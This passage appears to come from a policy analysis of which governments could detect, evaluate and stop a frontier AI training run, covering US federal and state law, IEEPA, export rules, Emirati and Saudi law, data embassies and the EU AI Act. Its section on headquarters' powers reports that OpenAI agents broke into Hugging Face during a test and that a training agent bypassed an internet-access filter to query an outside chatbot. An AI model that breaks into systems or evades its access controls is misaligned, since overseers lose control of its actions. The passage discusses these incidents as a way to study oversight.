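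However, the auditors work for the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Until then, it is hard to judge whether the auditors will examine checkpoints during a run or mainly review paperwork.

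Illinois will require large developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. The auditors will assess whether a company has complied with the law and its own safety plan. They may read unredacted documents, but the law does not require them to test the model independently. The developer may remove trade secrets and security information from the auditors' report before the state sees it.

### Deciding that a model is too dangerous

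The NSA director's designation is the nearest American equivalent of a trigger determination, but it doesn't require the developer to stop. It is meant to identify models for early government access and for sharing with trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions to authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The state laws leave the main decision to the developer. Under the Illinois text, a large developer must define the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, describe its precautions, and comply with its own plan. If OpenAI's plan said that training would stop when a model reached a particular level, continuing past that level could break Illinois law. But the company chooses the level and conducts the tests, and it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer in difficulty could therefore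 change its plan during a training run.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force might propose something firmer, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Trump announced this group of senior officials, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The president's science advisers are to write a report for it on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The force also plans a system through which developers would warn the government about hacks and other failures.

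Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, wants the government to check companies' safety claims independently. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he told CNBC, in an interview summarised by MeriTalk. If a company refused such checks, the government would need a legal basis for them. The force cannot create one because it is a coordinating body, but Congress could. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes outside evaluation and internal risk management, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

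### Stopping the run

The June order, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force create no power to halt training. The three state laws rely on financial penalties. In Illinois, the fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring a case, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips takes about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $70 million, so a single $1 million fine would add less than 2 percent. Damage to its reputation might deter the company more.

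SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits many of that bill's stricter requirements, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Illinois comes closer to a prohibition. It bars a large developer without a current disclosure statement from developing a model there, but it cannot refuse permission because of what the model can do. None of the three laws expressly authorises a halt order.

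The federal government would therefore have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose. The broadest such power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He may then prohibit people under American jurisdiction from engaging in transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

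Stargate UAE seems to meet the second condition, because G42 is building and paying for the site. A president could bar OpenAI and Oracle from dealing with G42 or using the cluster, wherever their staff were. This power applies more clearly to a run in Abu Dhabi than to one on an American company's own chips in Texas, where there may be no foreign property to regulate.

The foreign-threat condition is harder to meet if the danger comes from an American company's model. Government lawyers could point to the risk that a foreign intelligence service would steal the weights or that the host country would seize the cluster. They would have more trouble arguing that the model is a foreign threat because it is too capable. Congress has also excluded "informational materials" from IEEPA, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A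 developer might argue that weights and training data are such materials. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges would look closely at another new use of it.

An existing rule shows that restrictions under IEEPA can use a compute threshold. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI companies, based partly on the number of operations used to train a model. The rule controls who may finance the training, but the government has apparently never used IEEPA to stop an American developer's own run.

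Export law is a narrower option. Under the US export rule 15 CFR 744.6, "US persons" need a licence to support certain activities abroad, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some foreign military-intelligence projects, even when they send no American goods. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. "Support" can mean performing a service or doing one's job.

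The home country can restrict its engineers' work abroad as well as its chip exports, and such restrictions can interrupt that work quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department told Americans that they needed licences to support advanced chip production in China, and some companies withdrew their American staff from Chinese factories within days. In May 2025 the department warned that Americans could also need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese customer if they knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

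An ordinary commercial run at Stargate UAE is different, because training a general-purpose model that *could* help someone make a biological weapon is not the same as knowingly supporting a weapons programme. The department could send OpenAI a letter imposing a licence requirement because of the risk of such a use, but it would have to connect the run to one of the purposes that Congress listed. A capability trigger alone probably wouldn't be enough. The November 2026 export rule on remote computing doesn't cover such a run either. Its new data-center control concerns customers headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

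| Instrument | What brings a case within it | Could it cover an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi? | Power to halt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer volunteers a model | Yes | None |
| White House Accord | The company signed it | Yes | None |
| SB 53, California | Training or starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Yes, on its wording | None stated |
| RAISE Act, New York | A large enough model and activity at least partly in the state | Yes, if there is such a link | None stated |
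| SB 315, Illinois | A large enough model, with a filing duty for activity in the state | Yes, if there is such a link | None based on capability |
| IEEPA | A declared foreign threat and property with a foreign interest | Probably | Possible through a ban on transactions, but untried |
| 15 CFR 744.6 | A US person's support for a listed activity | Only if the run serves such an activity | Possible through a licence requirement, but untried for a commercial run |

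### Reaching a subsidiary abroad

These federal powers weaken if OpenAI trains through a company registered in Abu Dhabi with its own foreign staff. American sanctions on Iran once had the same weakness. Halliburton, the Texas oil-services company, worked in Iranian oil fields through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and operated from Dubai. Such business could be legal as long as the subsidiary acted independently and no American approved or assisted it.

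In 2012, Congress stopped American companies from using foreign subsidiaries to get around sanctions on Iran. The resulting Treasury rule, 31 CFR 560.215, forbids foreign companies that Americans own or control from knowingly doing with Iran what an American company may not do. A company falls under the rule if an American holds at least half its shares by vote or value, appoints a majority of its board, or otherwise controls its decisions. Congress made the American parent liable for the civil penalty, so the Treasury does not have to collect it from a foreign company.

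The government has enforced the rule. In 2020 Berkshire Hathaway agreed to pay about $4.1 million because its Turkish subsidiary, Iscar, had sold cutting tools that it knew would go to Iran. Managers in Turkey had hidden the trade from their American owners. The sales took place between 2012 and 2016, so the penalty came at least four years after the last of them. A penalty that slow could punish a forbidden training run lasting a few weeks, but it could prevent one only by deterring the parent company beforehand.

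Congress could apply the Iran rule's design to AI by making OpenAI liable if a company under its control continued training past a capability trigger. The control test would matter in the Gulf, where an American developer might hold a minority share in a joint venture and still supply the model, the training software and the senior engineers. The Iran rule covers only dealings with Iran, so Congress would have to pass a new law, or the president would have to defend a similar rule under IEEPA. A foreign court might also refuse to let the subsidiary obey.

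### What headquarters can do

A developer's engineers can start and monitor a training run abroad from their own offices, and they can usually stop it from the same account they used to start it.

Large runs also need maintenance, but software can do most of it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, during which unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, or roughly once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual intervention. Calling the engineers home would therefore not end a run promptly, because someone would still have to give the command to stop or cut off the software that restarts the job.

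OpenAI showed in 2026 that its headquarters could order a pause in training. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

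The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

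OpenAI's two pauses show that its managers can suspend many jobs for safety reasons, at considerable commercial cost. OpenAI did not say where the runs took place, so the pauses do not prove that it can stop a cluster in the Gulf. Both pauses were also voluntary. A developer that disagreed with a halt order might go to court, transfer a checkpoint or dispute the test results, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence of how quickly the government could overcome that resistance.

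A law requiring each company to pause would give it a much better defence against antitrust claims than a voluntary agreement to pause would. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that agree to stop together may face similar claims.

### When the developer leaves

A developer that dislikes its home state's rules can try to change its home state. This would mean putting a foreign company at the top of the group and moving the intellectual property, the weights and enough staff to run the business from abroad. Moving the chief executive is not enough. Halliburton's chief executive moved to Dubai in 2007, but the company remained American because it was still incorporated in Delaware.

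Smaller AI companies have moved abroad. Manus, whose founders built its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed late that year to sell itself to Meta. China's commerce ministry then opened a review of the sale, which shows that a home state may still claim authority over a company after it leaves. OpenAI has thousands of employees and deep ties to American investors and customers, so a move would take far longer and cost far more.

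Congress could also disregard a developer's change of home country if it exists mostly on paper, as American tax law already does in some cases. When an American company creates a new foreign parent company and its former shareholders still own at least 80 percent of the group, the tax authorities treat the parent as American. The rule makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the new country. If an AI law had a similar exception, a developer that really moved its research to Abu Dhabi would no longer count as American, and by then the United States would also have lost much of its practical control over it.

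The home country could control the export of weights before such a move. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which included licence requirements for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to many destinations. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

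### When the home government wants speed

A home state can have the legal authority and practical means to stop a training run and still prefer not to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because rival countries would continue, and he told CNBC that there was "no magical kill switch" to stop them. The administration has also opposed regulation by US states, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

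This reluctance has a serious basis, because an American halt order might reduce safety if it only let a less careful developer elsewhere reach the same capability first. But that concern is about stopping a whole country's progress, and a capability trigger could require a pause in one run while engineers repaired a specific fault. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own controls, which needed repair regardless of competitors' progress.

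Trump wants more control over where American companies build. On 20 November 2026 he said at a White House press conference that his government would "put a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centers abroad. According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". His only example was a project in Finland, which he said he would not allow. He did not name the company, but *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) noted that Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September.

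Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers was not yet a policy. He said he had not told his own officials, and he gave no rate, date or legal authority for it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that taxation belongs to Congress, where the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The Supreme Court's tariff judgment would make it harder for the president to impose the tax under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

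Even if Congress passed the tax, it might not cover Stargate UAE, where G42 is the builder and OpenAI would be an operator and customer. A tax on American companies that build abroad would not apply to such an arrangement unless Congress also taxed the rent. The tax would also not depend on how dangerous the computing was, since a company would owe it even for a data center that only answered customers' questions.

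A tax could still change who is responsible for a run. If it persuaded OpenAI to train in Texas, the United States would be both the home state and the host state, and American officials could enter the building with a warrant. But *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, published in The National, suggests that the threat could instead speed up home-grown AI development in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If Emirati companies trained the models with their own staff, the United States would lose its claim based on the developer's nationality. Some of the people quoted in the article are executives who hope to gain from less American competition, so their forecasts deserve some caution.

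### A home state without a frontier law

Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, had no law specifically on training frontier models as of autumn 2026. Its AI Security Institute is a strong testing body that examines models from American and British developers by agreement. If a British developer trained a model in Norway, the institute might be as able as any American agency to assess a checkpoint, but the developer could decline to provide one.

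The US federal government is in much the same position as Britain's, with voluntary tests and no dedicated power to stop a run. The clearest difference is in state law. California requires a large developer in San Francisco to publish its capability thresholds and report certain incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. British law imposes no such duties on British developers.

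A developer that has no duties under an AI law at home might still have them under American law. California's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on nationality, and the filing duty in Illinois can apply to any large developer that offers its model there. A London company that trained in Norway and sold its model in the United States could therefore have to report a safety incident to Illinois officials before any AI law required it to tell the British government.

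## What can the country that hosts the data center do?

A data center needs a site, a grid connection and local staff, and the host state has authority over all of them. In most countries a public authority must approve the building and a grid operator must agree to supply it. The police can enter with whatever warrant local law requires, and courts can give orders to companies operating there, freeze their assets or let officials seize equipment. Governments had these powers long before AI and can use them without a law on training runs.

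The host has the most influence before construction, when it can still refuse the project. A permit for a 200-megawatt cluster could require the operator to announce any training run above a compute threshold, admit inspectors, and install controls that disconnect one customer's machines without affecting the others. Adding such conditions to a working site is harder because the companies have already spent their money and may claim compensation. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that industry contracts now set out who pays when regulation changes. Competition for investment also discourages strict permits. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 is meant to triple the Union's data-center capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits for strategic projects.

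Existing European rules for data centers mostly concern security and resource use. Under the NIS 2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, operators must register with a national agency and manage the risk of attacks. A separate directive requires any data center with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report its energy and water efficiency, though A&O Shearman describe compliance as low. The first phase of Stargate Norway, at 230 megawatts, would be 460 times that threshold. Officials can learn from these reports that a site exists and how much electricity it uses, but not which developer is renting the chips or what model it is training.

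### What a power cut does

A large data center can keep running after its grid connection is cut. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while generators start, and the generators may have fuel for a day or more. Some sites also have their own power plants. To shut the data center down quickly, officials would therefore need the operator's help or their own people inside the building. They would probably also reduce the load in steps, because suddenly losing 200 megawatts of demand can disrupt the grid for other users.

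When the chips lose power, the weights in their working memory disappear, but the checkpoints on disk survive. If the software saved a checkpoint every hour, a run on 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour would lose at most $250,000 of work. Training could resume when the power returned.

A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger than the weights alone, because it also contains running averages that guide how the software adjusts each weight. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Sending it takes about three hours at 10 gigabits a second and less than 20 minutes at 100 gigabits a second. A host that wanted to stop the run from continuing elsewhere should therefore disconnect the network before cutting the power. This would still fail if the developer had already sent out an earlier checkpoint.

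None of these steps reveals what the model can do, which testers can learn only by questioning a working copy. Officials could use an electricity meter to judge whether a site was large enough to exceed a compute threshold. At the rate estimated for Stargate UAE's chips, 200 megawatts could support at most about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. But meter readings don't show whether the chips were training a model.

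Seizing the disks may not give the host country's officials a readable copy of the model, because developers can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in another country. If officials did obtain readable weights, they could use the dangerous model themselves or lose it to thieves. A developer could reasonably resist an inspection because of these risks, even if the host's safety concerns were sincere.

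A power cut could also disrupt the host's own services. OpenAI has described Stargate UAE as a site for nationwide access to ChatGPT. In April 2026 the Emirati cabinet announced a plan to move half of federal government services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. If one site handled both the training run and those services, shutting it down would interrupt government work. Disconnecting only the training machines would be less disruptive, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster and would know best which machines those were.

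### Emirati law and the people who could test a model

According to Mondaq, the United Arab Emirates has no general AI statute. Its law on AI consists of data-protection and cybercrime rules, rules for sectors such as banking and health, separate data-protection regimes in two financial free zones, and a non-binding charter of principles. None of these requires a developer to report a frontier training run, submit a checkpoint for testing, or stop at a capability trigger.

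Some of the general laws could still apply to a training run. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists a 2021 cybercrime law that creates liability for unauthorised access. If an agent in training at Stargate UAE broke into an outside computer system, prosecutors might use that law, but only after the intrusion. A 2018 law on "Projects of Future Nature" allows interim licences for new kinds of AI business. Officials might attach safety conditions to such a licence, although the law is meant to help companies test and expand new products.

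Data-protection law could apply because training data often contains personal information. But according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the UAE's main data-protection statute, in force since 2022, still lacked implementing regulations in June 2026, and the government had not clearly named an authority to supervise private companies under it. Even if fully enforced, the statute would protect only personal information, so it would not address models that are dangerous for other reasons.

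The most obvious federal body to regulate training runs is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the government created on 14 June 2026 from the AI Office, the data office and the digital-government branch of the telecoms regulator. It reports directly to the cabinet. Its announced tasks include a national AI strategy, standards for managing data and AI, compliance across federal bodies, and support for cybersecurity, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026). The published list does not include testing frontier models. Mondaq cautions that the Authority may not yet be able to give orders to private companies, because its stated mandate mainly concerns the federal government. The Authority can propose legislation, however, so a future Emirati law on training might begin there.

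The emirate of Abu Dhabi has its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. According to Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government*, the council develops regulatory frameworks and also promotes Abu Dhabi as a global hub for new technology. Those two tasks would conflict if the council had to decide whether to halt a training run at the emirate's largest AI project.

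The Emirates do have people who understand large models. The state-backed Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon language models, including Falcon-H1 models with up to 34 billion weights. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE president, said in October that the institute had first competed at the frontier and then turned more towards smaller, specialised systems (Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026)). The institute's engineers could probably run published tests on an American checkpoint. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would also require specialists in that field, and some of the necessary knowledge is secret.

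Access is the harder problem, because OpenAI would control the checkpoint and the Emirates have no law that specifically entitles officials to one. Al Bannai said that a country unable to control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". He was talking about countries that use foreign models, but a country that hosts a foreign training run can be in the same position.

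Measures against theft may make access even harder. On 15 November 2026 the Emirates, Britain and several other countries signed a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Security that keeps outsiders away from a model's weights will also tend to keep local inspectors away from them, unless the developer and the host agree on a secure way to test the model.

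### Saudi Arabia's plan for foreign law on its own soil

Saudi Arabia doesn't have a frontier-training law either. Its data and AI authority, SDAIA, has published a guideline on generative AI, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* classes as non-binding. SDAIA also oversees the kingdom's data-protection law and developed an Arabic language model, ALLaM, so it has some of the technical knowledge that testing requires. But no statute gives it the job of testing foreign developers' models for dangerous abilities.

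In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft would allow foreign governments and companies to keep data and run services in the country under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). A digital embassy or data embassy is all or part of a data center where the host agrees that another state's law applies. The draft does not regulate AI, despite its name, and CMS reported in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not enacted it.

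The draft provides for three types of hub. A private hub would hold only the data of a foreign state that had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and it would operate under that state's law, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. An extended hub would also let a private data-center company host services under a further arrangement with the foreign state. In a virtual hub, a customer's data and applications would be subject to the law of a designated foreign country, normally the customer's own. OpenAI could not use a private hub for a commercial training run because it isn't a state, but an extended or virtual hub might suit it.

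The best-known working example is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which operates under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records there, such as its population and land registers, so that its government could keep functioning after an attack at home. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. This arrangement most closely resembles the Saudi private hub. Copies of a land register pose little danger to Luxembourg or anyone else, so Luxembourg gave up little by agreeing not to inspect them. A host that gave a frontier training run the same protection would give up control of something much more dangerous.

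Under the Saudi draft, officials could enter a private hub only in response to a critical threat, such as a fire or a national emergency, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. A dangerous model might count as a national emergency, but officials would first have to know about it. Saudi Arabia would keep broader rights over virtual hubs. Its authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that processing a customer's content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or another state, according to Pinsent Masons. A model that helped people attack a foreign power grid might meet that test. Authorities could rely on this wording to order a halt, but it does not mention halt orders, and no provision in the draft takes effect when a model reaches a given level of capability.

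The Saudi council of ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons, the law would then continue to apply to the hub for 120 days. That would give a foreign government time to move its records, but it would also give a developer time to complete several three-week training runs. To stop a run quickly, Saudi officials would have to use their emergency rights.

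Choosing American law for a Saudi virtual hub would not give American officials the power to halt training, since no federal statute specifically grants it. Bird & Bird explain that foreign courts could order the production, disclosure or preservation of a hub's content, and that Saudi authorities would help to enforce final orders. This could help American officials obtain a checkpoint if a court ordered its disclosure. Those powers don't include stopping the computation, so Saudi Arabia would have to provide expressly for stop orders if hubs were to host frontier training.

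The host keeps some physical control over a digital embassy whatever the terms of the agreement, because the electricity comes from outside the embassy. Luxembourg or Saudi Arabia could cut off a building's electricity without entering it. That might break the agreement and would discourage other customers, so a host would probably do it only in an extreme case. A better agreement would let the host stop the machines under agreed conditions without giving it the right to read what is on them.

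### When the host is also an investor

Gulf governments have invested in the companies whose training runs they might have to stop. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42, the builder of Stargate UAE, and chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has backed OpenAI, the site's main user. According to Directors' Institute, he also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, which writes AI policy for the emirate.

His business interests extend to the American president's family. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, a critical article by two Carnegie Endowment researchers, reports that he bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that relatives of President Trump helped to found. The purchase gives outsiders a reason to doubt a decision that two such closely connected governments made in private, especially because Washington lifted its limits on chip sales to the Emirati government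 and G42 in July 2026. However, the purchase does not prove that either government would ignore a dangerous model.

A host that halted a training run would lose rent, investment returns and perhaps future projects, while every country the model might have harmed would share the benefit of preventing a disaster. This gives an investing host a reason to wait for stronger evidence than a neutral authority would need. European governments can have a similar conflict of interest. For example, Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, owns part of the AI developer Mistral.

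But a host also has good reasons to care about safety. The Emirates want to sell AI services around the world, and a disaster traced to Abu Dhabi could ruin that business. Their government expects to depend on AI agents, so a deceptive or unreliable model could harm it directly. Al Bannai said the company that builds a model should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe, and called for independent reviews and common benchmarks.

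His position also shows the limits of this interest in safety. He said "Nobody is going to slow down" and did not propose stopping any training. He leads the council that oversees the Technology Innovation Institute, which is developing a product to block harmful actions by AI agents, so Abu Dhabi may profit from some kinds of safety work. The Emirates' concern for their reputation is a good reason to expect them to support testing, but it is weaker evidence that they would cut off a major investment because of an uncertain test result.

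### Why Europe's AI Act follows the market

The EU's AI Act has much more detailed rules than any Gulf law, but few of them depend on where a data center is. Article 2(1)(a), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are established. The provider is usually the developer, and a general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

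Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas and sold access to it in Paris. The sale would bring the model under the Act, which would presume from the training compute that the model posed a systemic risk, meaning a danger with large effects across the Union. OpenAI would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. If OpenAI trained an identical model in Germany but never made it available in the Union or used it there, these duties would not apply, even though the training relied on German chips, electricity and staff.

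Article 2(8) more directly excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this as excluding both the main training run and the later training that improves a model. In another version of the same summary, it says more cautiously that activities before deployment do not "per se" trigger the Act. This caution is sensible because other articles require work to begin before release when a model is intended for the European market.

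Article 52 of the EU AI Act applies according to where a model will be sold or used, rather than where it is trained. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition or after it learns that the model will do so. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their computing in advance. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission asks them to estimate the total before a large training run begins. The Commission might therefore learn of a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi while it was still under way, if the developer intended to sell the model in Europe. It would have no such right to be notified of a run in Germany if the developer had no plans to use or sell the model in the Union.

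The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A voluntary code of practice covers training in more detail. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if they find those risks acceptable. This is close to a capability trigger, though the company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable. The promise also covers signatories' training runs outside Europe if the resulting model falls under the Act.

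### Models that never leave the company

A developer could train a model in Europe and then use it only internally, perhaps to write software or help design its successor. The AI Act's wording leaves room for dispute about whether it covers such models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a preprint from Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides.

The argument against covering these models starts from the Act's distinction between models and systems. A system combines a model with other components, such as an interface or tools that let it act. Article 2(1)(a) covers placing systems on the market or putting them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On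 this reading, a developer could use a very capable model internally for years without coming under the Act's rules for such models.

The other side relies on employees' use of the model. A model that writes code and runs experiments normally does so as part of a system, and Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models. He also discusses a broader reading, in which any business use could count as placing on the market, but acknowledges that it strains the ordinary meaning of the words.

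Recital 97 has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Frontier developers probably cannot use it, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it is unavailable for models with systemic risk. Only the EU's courts can settle whether that interpretation is correct, and they can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

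A developer might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year and treats product research separately. By analogy, a small model that researchers trained to study deception could qualify, but a frontier model that a company used to help build its next commercial model probably could not.

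The case for covering a finished internal model is therefore fairly strong if staff in the EU use it. It is much weaker for a model still in training, because even the broad reading requires someone to use the model. The location of the data center might matter in one situation, where a model runs on chips in Germany but all its users are in California. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is "use in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how authorities will interpret that phrase.

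### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92 its AI Office can evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission therefore has a firmer right to assess a model than American federal agencies have under their voluntary programme.

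Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue binding.

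The article does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that pausing further training is a measure to reduce risk, especially if the developer is improving a model already on sale in Europe. The developer could reply that training a new version is development activity under Article 2(8). If a model had no connection to the European market, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw from sale and probably no power to begin an evaluation.

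The fines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, compared with at most $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request under Article 93. It cannot send officers into a data center in Texas, but the threat of losing the European market might persuade the company to cooperate.

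Inside the Union, different authorities control the building and the model. German courts and police have authority over a site in Germany, but the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Germany could not simply add its own halt order to those rules because, according to the Act's preamble, it prevents member states from restricting AI development more than it allows. However, each state remains responsible for its own national security, and governments have emergency powers over companies, such as those the Dutch government used in 2025 to intervene at the chipmaker Nexperia. A member state could therefore stop a run in an emergency, but it might have to defend the decision in court.

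| Task | United Arab Emirates | European Union and its member states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about a run | Permits, power data and G42's role as builder, but no specific duty to report training | Permits and energy reports from the site, and notice to the Commission if the model is meant for the EU market |
| Assessing the model | Some skilled staff, but no specific right to a checkpoint | A Commission right to evaluate models covered by the Act |
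| Making a trigger determination | No body with this task | The Commission can find a systemic risk, but the Act sets no fixed capability trigger |
| Stopping the run | Physical control of the site, but no dedicated halt order | General and emergency powers for member states, and power over sales for the Commission |

### Norway and Britain as hosts

Norway is one of three non-EU countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's market law to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is marked as relevant to the EEA. Such laws take effect in Norway only after the EEA's joint committee adopts them and Norway carries them into its own law. Even then, whether the AI Act's rules applied would depend on where a developer offers the model. To control a run at Stargate Norway, the government would need to set its own conditions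 for data centers. It already requires operators to register, and in 2025 it announced plans to temporarily ban new data centers for the most power-intensive kinds of cryptocurrency mining, so it has been willing to distinguish between uses of computing power. Britain is better prepared to assess a model because it has the AI Security Institute, and it treats data centers as critical national infrastructure. It might also be able to stop a run under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatened serious damage to human welfare and existing powers might not be enough, ministers could make temporary regulations to take over property or prohibit an activity. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. Thirty days would be long enough to interrupt a run of several weeks, but ministers would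 first need convincing evidence about the model.

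## What can the cloud provider's home country do?

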